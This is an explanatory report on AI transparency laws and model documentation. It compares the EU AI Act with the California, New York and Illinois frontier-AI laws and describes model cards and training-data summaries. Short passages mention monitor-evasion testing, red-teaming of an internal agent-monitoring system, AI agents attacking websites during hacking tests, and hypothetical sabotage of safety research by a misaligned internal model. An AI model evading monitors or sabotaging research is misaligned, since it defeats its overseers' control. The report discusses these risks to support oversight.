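# Transparency requirements for AI systems and what they do for safety

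## What AI transparency means and how it could make AI safer

AI transparency means that people who need information about an AI system and the company behind it can get information that is true and usable. Transparency requirements are rules that oblige companies to provide some of it. A company makes a disclosure when it gives specific information to a specific audience, such as the public, a regulator, a customer or a researcher. For example, a bank might tell an applicant why its software turned down a loan, or an AI company might report to a state government on a model it has not released.

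Disclosure makes AI safer only if someone acts differently because of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats transparency as a means to accountability but adds that transparency alone is often not enough to achieve it. A requirement can therefore be assessed by which facts it reveals, who receives them, and what the recipients can then do.

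### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or images. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers set these strengths, called weights, by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

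Developers don't write the behaviour of such a model line by line, so nobody can look it up in the code. Developers have to test for it instead. An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

A system is one or more models plus the other parts that make a usable product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The difference matters to readers of disclosures because a filter that blocks harmful answers may be part of the system rather than the model. A company that builds its own product directly on the model would then not get the filter.

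A developer is an organisation that builds a model or system, and a deployer is an organisation that puts it to use. A downstream provider often sits between them, building its own product on another company's model. A frontier model is one of the most advanced general models of its time.

### Three kinds of transparency, and two things that resemble them

Companies can disclose what a system can do, including dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. They can document a model by keeping a structured written record of what it is, how they trained and tested it, and what it should not be used for. They can also explain why the system produced a particular answer or decision. A company can do one of these well and still fail at the others. For example, a bank may have excellent documentation for its credit-scoring model but be unable to tell an applicant which facts led to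 the rejection.

Explanation is easy to confuse with interpretability, which researchers who work on large neural networks usually take to mean the study of a model's internal computations. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where the data behind language models comes from, notes that authors often use the two terms interchangeably, though a growing number now separate them. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, applies explainability to a single prediction and interpretability to the model as a whole. Whichever term is used, a rule can require an explanation that researchers cannot yet provide. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output in a large model, and the available techniques rely on large simplifying assumptions.

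When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which helps researchers inspect it closely. But most developers who release weights keep back the training data and code. The weights themselves are several billion numbers, and a hospital cannot tell from reading them which patients the model gets wrong. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models had been more transparent on average, but warned that such developers will not necessarily be more transparent. Releasing weights also carries risks that publishing a written report does not, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

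### Four routes from information to safety

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and abroad, including corporate financial reporting, nutrition labels and school report cards. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Applied to AI, this suggests that a disclosure may achieve nothing unless it is true and reaches someone who understands it and can act on it.

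**Transparency can help customers avoid uses that a system isn't suited to.** *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a study of model documentation, lists a model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses and limits among the facts that prospective users need to decide whether to use it. But a developer's accurate test scores can still mislead buyers. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable versions.

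The other weak point is whether people understand what is disclosed. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited participants partly through an online survey platform and partly through their own contacts, and they asked about satisfaction, not comprehension. Still, the gap is what one would expect if technical people write documents for other technical people.

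**Outsiders find errors that the developer missed.** Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a harm, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and there are far more of them than any company could hire. To find some errors, though, they may need access to the system itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, which he could not have done with a public report alone. Outsiders also need permission to look. Many developers' terms of service have prohibited safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for it.

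**Developers can be held to what they said.** A published commitment gives others a record against which to check a developer's later conduct. This may improve conduct even before anyone enforces the commitment. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit. The commitment has to be precise, though, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise to test its models "thoroughly", and a company that expects punishment for broken promises has a reason to write vague ones. Enforcement also requires an outside party with power over the company, such as a court, a regulator or a large customer, and that party needs evidence of a breach, which may have to come from a whistleblower.

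**Governments see risks early.** According to Bommasani and colleagues, a government can use disclosed information to buy AI, design policy and decide where to spend limited enforcement resources. The usual obstacle is that the government can't act quickly enough. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years, so an early warning can still come too late if the agency that receives it doesn't already have the powers and staff to respond.

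### What a hospital needs and what a state agency needs

Suppose a hospital is considering triage software, which ranks arriving patients by urgency. Most of all, it needs to know how often the software rates an urgent patient as able to wait, with separate figures for children, old people and patients who speak little of the local language. It also needs to know whether the test hospitals resembled its own, what the software does with incomplete records, and whether the vendor can change the underlying model without notice. Results from real use matter more than test scores. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. These facts, unlike the amount of computing power used in training, would help the hospital decide whether to refuse the product, insist on a trial, or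 put a nurse's judgement ahead of the software's.

A state agency that watches a frontier developer has a different problem. The model that worries it may have no customers yet. Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of disclosures for this situation, and it reads quite unlike a product sheet:

- which tasks the company gives its internal models, such as writing code, generating training data or evaluating other models
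- how long those models run without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days)
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether anyone has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it
- how far the internal models have moved ahead of the public ones in areas such as hacking
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

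The agency can use such facts to ask harder questions, open an investigation or warn legislators. Some of these facts would also help competitors or attackers, so Charnock and colleagues would give the public a summary and regulators the details. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but as Charnock and colleagues read it, the law does not specify what the summaries must include about internal deployments.

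If the triage vendor built its product on a frontier developer's model, the hospital and the agency may well be looking at the same model. A single document written for both would make the error rates the hospital needs hard to find, and would probably still leave out what the agency wants to know.

### Why rules for consumer agents would leave gaps

A consumer agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a customer, such as booking a trip or ordering groceries. Consumer agents are a natural place for rules to start because there is a product and a buyer who can be informed at the time of sale, but several serious risks involve no product, buyer or sale.

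Some risks arise in training, where the choice of data can determine whether a model acquires dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Other risks arise in testing. In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' ability to hack, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A label for consumers would not have protected the owners of those websites.

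Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, raises a further difficulty because the model may be helping to build its successors. If it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend), or if an intruder had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data for the next model. Charnock and colleagues list these as possibilities, not as recorded events, but only the company would be in a position to notice them.

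Some people affected by an AI system never chose it. A loan applicant, for example, has no say in which credit-scoring software the bank uses. Market pressure does little for the applicant, since a bank may be content with a cheap model that turns away some good borrowers. The applicant needs an explanation and someone at the bank with the authority to reconsider. This position is common. Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI*, cites polling by the Pew Research Center in which only one in ten Americans felt a great deal of control over whether AI is used in their lives. Drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but Bommasani and colleagues doubt that individuals can meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once it is in wide use.

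### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Legislators addressing these risks face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes faster than evidence about its dangers accumulates. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful and may be hard to repeal, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared for harm.

The evidence on AI-enabled hacking became stronger in less than a year and a half. In June 2025 the California report still listed it among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

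The California report recommended policy that produces evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state relies on their expertise and requires them to publish what they know about risks and safeguards. They also have money at stake, so independent evaluators, researchers and whistleblowers need the means to check what developers publish. Lawmakers can adopt firmer rules later if the evidence supports them. The report argues that the burden on companies is modest, because they already produce much of the information for their own use.

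Its argument for the second half of the motto is historical. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but spent years publicly casting doubt on them. Regulation in 1966 required one mild line of warning on each packet, which was what the companies had lobbied for. The warning was true and reached every smoker, but it conveyed very little of what the industry knew. Similarly, energy companies modelled global warming with some accuracy from the 1960s to the 1980s while stressing uncertainty in public.

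The energy case supports the argument less clearly than the tobacco case. According to the report, the companies' findings agreed with independent academic projections, so governments already had access to much of the science, though the companies could make it look doubtful. This supports independent checking more strongly than it supports the claim that more disclosure would have changed policy. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers.

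The approach as a whole faces several objections. Developers can only disclose what they know, and the report concedes that they do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Critics also warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal but nothing changes. And requiring disclosure does not fully resolve the evidence dilemma, since somebody must still decide in advance which dangers to measure. These are objections to relying on disclosure alone, which the report does not propose. But they make verification more important, and the people who would do it are not yet in a strong position. Jefferson Public Radio notes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine.

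Ziosi presents SB 53 as the motto turned into law, since companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The Carnegie report calls the law a first step and says California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. If that happens, even accurate reports might not help much, because a quarterly summary could describe models the company has already replaced.

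## Deciding who must disclose what, and to whom

A company can work out what it must disclose by checking whether a law covers it or its system, which documents that law requires, and who receives each one. It has to repeat this for every law, because a developer can fall into the strictest category under EU law and not have to disclose anything under California law.

As of December 2026, the laws that matter most for general models are the EU AI Act and three American state laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU Act applies in stages, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed one of the largest stages.

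### Who the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word.

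The 10^26 figure is the total number of computing operations used in training, but it is easy to mistake for a speed. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis of the bill, mistakenly uses "per second" when describing an earlier proposal. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26. The developer must also count the computing it uses for fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

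Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws don't directly settle whether a company that heavily retrains an open-weight model is a frontier developer. California and New York define the developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, which suggests that the original developer's computing doesn't count toward the retraining company's total. Illinois's wording is looser.

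### Who the EU Act covers

The EU Act has no revenue threshold. It applies to providers, who develop a model or system (or have one developed) and market it under their own name, and to deployers, who use a system professionally. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that a provider is covered if it supplies the Union market, wherever it is based and even if it offers its model free of charge in the course of business. An American vendor with no European sales is also covered if somebody uses its system's output in the Union.

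The Act sorts models by computing power and systems by use. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the Union. A system is high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or triaging emergency patients, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. Computing power does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so even a small credit-scoring program that runs on a laptop can be.

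### What developers owe in Europe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare four documents. It keeps technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and it gives separate documentation to downstream providers so that they understand the model they are building on. It also writes a policy for complying with copyright law and publishes a summary of the content it used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the first two documents, unless the model poses systemic risk.

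A provider whose model reaches the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. In that notice, it may argue that the model is less dangerous than the computing power used to train it suggests. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

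Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California, where the reports are public, with the EU, where developers disclose to regulators. That is broadly right, but the EU's public training-data summary is an important exception, because none of the three state laws requires anything like it. Those laws also have no counterpart to the EU's downstream documentation.

The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation for the authorities, write instructions for the deployer and, for most listed uses, register the system in an EU database. The deployer must tell people when it uses such a system to make or support decisions about them.

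The EU has now postponed most of these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The duties in Article 50, which include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, still apply from 2 August 2026 (Cobalt, 2026).

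The postponement affects the hospitals, employers and banks that buy high-risk systems much more than it affects the AI Office. These buyers must wait at least another year before the law guarantees them instructions, while the AI Office can already ask a model developer for its documentation.

### What developers owe in the states

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The report would take little time to write, and most of it would appear on an ordinary product page.

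Large frontier developers must also use their transparency reports to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their own safety rules. Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A triage model that misjudged one patient in a hundred would fall outside this definition, even if many hospitals used it.

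The developer's safety rules form a second public document, the frontier AI framework. It covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that writes one framework for both states should follow New York's standard.

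Developers also send the government two more kinds of document in confidence, both exempt from public-records laws. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and a contact for the state, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights Illinois's main addition, a yearly independent audit that neither California nor New York requires. California's bill would also have required audits starting in 2030,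 but its sponsors removed the requirement in response to opposition.

Illinois's statute delays only the framework and the audit to 2028, though some summaries can be read as delaying all of the main duties. The transparency report has no later date of its own, so it is required from 1 January 2027, like the rest of the Act. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. The developer will probably use the framework it already publishes for California.

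| Law | Who is covered | What the public gets | What the government gets | What others get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Any such model on the EU market | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request | Documentation for downstream providers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| EU: systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 operations, or by Commission decision | As above | Also a notice within two weeks, and serious incidents | As above | As above |
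| EU: high-risk systems | Listed uses and certain regulated products | Database entry for most listed uses | Technical documentation | Instructions for deployers; notice to people affected | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; framework (large developers) | Incidents; internal-use summaries (large developers), to the Office of Emergency Services | – | 1 January 2026 |
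| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, plus ownership statement (large developers), to an office in the Department of Financial Services | – | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report (large developers) | Same as New York, to the Emergency Management Agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | – | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### Congress, South Korea and China

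Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power over AI than any state has. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding safety standards. Its July version would have replaced state laws on frontier safety (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so a developer should check which version a summary describes. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would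 take 18 months to come into force.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines the American and European approaches. It requires companies to manage the risks of models above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and report the results to the science ministry, and it sets separate rules for "high-impact" uses such as health care. China's rules on generative AI depend mainly on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, whatever the size of the model. Some Chinese researchers favour a different approach for frontier safety. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a proposal by a group of scholars based mainly in Beijing with contributors from several countries, defines frontier AI by what it can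 do and sets no computing threshold.

### Three cases

Suppose developer A used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model, had revenue of $600 million last year, and sells in all three states and in Europe. It is above both American thresholds and far above the European one.

A should already have a frontier AI framework and a transparency report with risk summaries on its website, and should be sending internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. In January 2027 it must file ownership statements in New York and Illinois and start sending internal-use summaries and any incident reports to those states as well. It can reuse most of the text. All three states' laws accept a transparency report that forms part of a longer system card, though Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. A year later, A also becomes subject to an audit under Illinois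 law. In Europe, A must notify the AI Office of its systemic-risk model and provide technical documentation if the office asks for it. It must also publish its training-data summary and give documentation to any company that builds on the model.

Developer B used 3 × 10^25 operations and has revenue of $80 million. In the United States it has no obligations under these laws, regardless of its revenue, because its model used less than a third of the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. B should still keep count of the operations it uses, because another 7 × 10^25 spent training the same model would bring it to the threshold. If B starts training a successor that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer on that day.

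In the EU, B's model is at three times the systemic-risk threshold. If B puts the model on the market there, it will have almost all the same obligations as A, even if it gives the weights away. B could try to persuade the Commission that its model lacks the capabilities that justify the label. Otherwise, with $80 million in revenue, B must run a safety programme that no American state would require of it.

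The hospital from the previous section bought its triage software from a vendor. Because it has trained no model, it has no duties under the three state laws, even if the software runs on developer A's model. Those laws also give it very little information. A's transparency report would cover intended uses and weapons risks, but not how often the software misjudges a child with a high fever. An American hospital's own duties come from health, privacy and discrimination law, and it has to get the error rates through its contract with the vendor.

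A European hospital is in a better position, at least legally. Emergency triage is on the high-risk list, so the model's developer must inform the vendor. From December 2027, the vendor must also give the hospital instructions for use that cover accuracy and known limits. The hospital will then have to follow those instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the software, and tell patients that it is used in decisions about them. A public hospital must also assess the software's effect on patients' fundamental rights before first use and send the result to the national authority. Before the Omnibus passed, Agent Liability EU (2026) expected the assessment duty to move to 2 December 2027 with the others.

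Software already on the market when the duties begin is largely exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. A private hospital that buys today may therefore wait much longer than a year for its instructions, so it should ask for them in the contract. A hospital can also become a provider itself if its staff start to rank emergency patients with a general chatbot that nobody sold for that use. This changes the system's intended purpose, and as the provider the hospital would have to write the technical documentation.

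Triage software may also be a medical device. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already offers equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones. Until then, a vendor of such software can't be sure which requirements it will have to meet.

### Why legislators chose computing power and revenue

The argument for basing a law's coverage on computing power is that a developer budgets its training run months ahead, so it can tell before it starts whether the law will apply. In its analysis, the California committee adds that progress has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the most advanced models of any period are generally those that took the most computing power to train.

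SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether people can determine their status under the law before training or deployment, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on computing power meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because the developer holds the records and outsiders can only estimate how much computing power was used.

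The revenue threshold serves a different purpose, which is to identify companies that can afford a compliance team, since revenue is little guide to how dangerous a model is. The legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's sponsors raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, in the same round of changes that removed the audits and excluded all models below the computing threshold.

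### What the thresholds miss

The committee's analysis, written by the legislature's own staff, names DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, as an example of a modern frontier model. But R1 falls outside the law's definition, so the law would have imposed no requirements on it. R1 was built on a base model that uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the California threshold and a third of the European one.

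R1 is not an exception, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training. The World Internet Conference report notes that computing power used while a model is answering has significantly improved its performance on complex problems, but the state laws count only the computing power used in training. The report also describes capability gains from connecting models to tools and to one another, which a count for a single model misses. A specialised biology model may also be dangerous without being general enough to count as a foundation model. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which say that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

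The revenue threshold also leaves gaps. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and keep it in-house. It would not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not released the model, or send summaries about internal use, because its revenue is too low for it to count as a large developer. The state would learn about the model only if an incident occurred. Because the threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, a company that passes $500 million in February also has until the following January before the heavier duties apply. In New York and Illinois, only large developers can be fined, so smaller ones have duties but face no stated penalty for breaching them.

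These gaps matter less if the dangerous models all come from a few rich companies, which is roughly what the legislators assumed. That was reasonable for the newest capabilities in 2025, but it becomes less so as each capability gets cheaper to reproduce, because the threshold stays fixed while the computing power needed to reach a given level of danger falls.

### What the alternatives would cost

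The simplest fix is to lower the computing threshold. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover developer B but not R1, and a threshold low enough to include R1 would also cover many models that pose no catastrophic risk. Their developers would have to pay for assessments that mostly find nothing.

Legislators have also tried using training cost as a threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's original bill required more than $100 million in computing costs in addition to 10^26 operations, before the state adopted California's definition. Training cost is a poor threshold because the price of computing changes. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. On chips twice as fast at the same rent, the same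 model would cost about $70 million to train and the law would no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous.

Defining coverage by capability would base the law on what legislators care about. The World Internet Conference report does this, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set duties according to what a system can do. But someone must test a model to find out whether the law applies, and dangerous-capability tests are expensive and open to dispute. A developer also could not know before training whether the law would cover its model. And a company that tested carelessly would find fewer dangerous capabilities and might conclude that it was exempt. A capability rule therefore needs an outside tester, or at least a minimum set of tests that every developer above some size must run.

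Rules based on use, like Europe's high-risk list, place the duty to disclose near the people who may be harmed. Of the rules discussed here, only these help the hospital much. But someone has to keep the list current, and the rules do little about a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

Combining tests looks better than relying on any one. The EU Act comes closest to this. Computing power above a threshold creates a presumption, which the developer can contest, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of business users. Such a rule could have covered R1. But it gives developers less certainty and the AI Office more work, since the office needs staff who can judge a model's capabilities and defend the decision in court.

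An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. If the department concludes that the 10^26 threshold is wrong, the legislature will have to pass another bill to change it.

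## Writing the documentation of a model and its training data

A model's documentation is the only account of it that many buyers see before they sign a contract. Most of today's documentation formats are based on two academic proposals, one for models and one for datasets.

### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with every model they release. A model card names the developer, describes the intended uses and reports test results. Most importantly, it breaks down the results by group, such as age, sex or skin tone, because a good average can hide a high error rate for a minority.

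*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, proposed similar documentation for datasets. The idea came from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. In a dataset's datasheet, the people who assembled it explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. If a model card shows that a model makes more mistakes with children, the datasheet for its training data might show why, for instance that few of the records came from children.

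System cards came later, with large general models. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) included examples of the model's behaviour before and after the company added safeguards. System cards added descriptions of tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the protections around the model. They can run to more than a hundred pages but usually contain little about training data. According to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), developers used to reveal more about their data but became more secretive to protect their competitive position and avoid liability. The EU and California now have rules specifically on training data.

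### The EU Model Documentation Form

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives companies that sign it a standard way to prepare the documentation that the EU AI Act requires for authorities and downstream providers. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Its appendix, the *Model Documentation Form*, lists the items to record and who may receive each one.

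| Part of the form | What downstream providers get unasked | What authorities can get on request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the provider and model, release dates, any model it was built from | The same, plus evidence that the model is authentic |
| Model properties | Type of architecture, kinds and maximum sizes of input and output, number of parameters (weights) within a range | Much the same, plus the main design choices; for the AI Office, the number of parameters to two significant figures |
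| Distribution and licences | How they can obtain the model, the type of licence, any code or data released with it | All distribution channels in the EU, a link to the licence |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable types of system, required hardware and software, means of integration | The same, except for hardware, software and integration |
| Training process | Nothing | Stages and methods of training, reasons for the key choices |
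| Data | Kinds of data, categories of source, cleaning methods | The same, plus how the provider obtained the data, how much there was, which fields, regions and languages it covers, and measures against unsuitable or biased data |
| Computing power and energy | Nothing | Training time, computing operations, energy used in training, computing power needed to run the model |

Most entries are short. The recommended length is about 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. National authorities get less precise figures than the AI Office. For example, if training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office can obtain that number, while a national authority learns only the order of magnitude.

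National authorities also have to go through the AI Office to get information from the form. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. A company might fill in the whole form and never send it to a government. But it must update the form when the model changes and keep the old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the model causes harm years later, investigators can see what the company recorded at the time.

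The form has no field for test results, error rates or known limitations, which is a serious gap for anyone building a product. A vendor building triage software on a general-purpose model would learn which uses the developer intends, but would have to ask how often the model misreads a doctor's note. Under the code, the developer must then provide any further information the vendor needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days. A vendor that gets no useful answer can turn to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

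### The EU's public summary of training data

Even providers of open-source models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides it into three parts.

The first part identifies the provider and the model and describes the data as a whole, including its types, its languages, its size, and the date collection ended. The provider gives the size by choosing one of three ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The largest datasets in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

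The second part lists the sources. How much the provider must reveal depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. It describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data:** the provider states only whether it has licences from rights holders, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio.
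- **Other private data:** the provider names a dataset only if its use is already public, or if the provider wants to make it so.
- **Scraped websites:** the provider names its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), gives the dates, describes the kinds of site, and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
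- **User data:** the provider states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models, or on data from its other products.
- **Synthetic data:** the provider names the general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and describes any others.
- **Everything else:** the provider describes sources such as scanned archives or examples that it paid people to label.

The third part explains how the provider respected website owners' refusals to have their content mined and how it removed illegal material.

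The summary leaves out the exact proportions of the mix. It also doesn't have to cover documents that a system retrieves while answering, so a hospital could not use it to check which treatment guidelines its triage software draws on. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people enforce their rights, above all copyright and data protection. The Commission also expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the data is, and researchers to use it to study the model's limits and risks.

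### California's twelve categories

California's training data law, AB 2013, is separate from SB 53 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems and services released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, even for free. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so Developer B from the previous section, which has no duties under SB 53, would have to comply if it offered its model in California.

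Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets that includes:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
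7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
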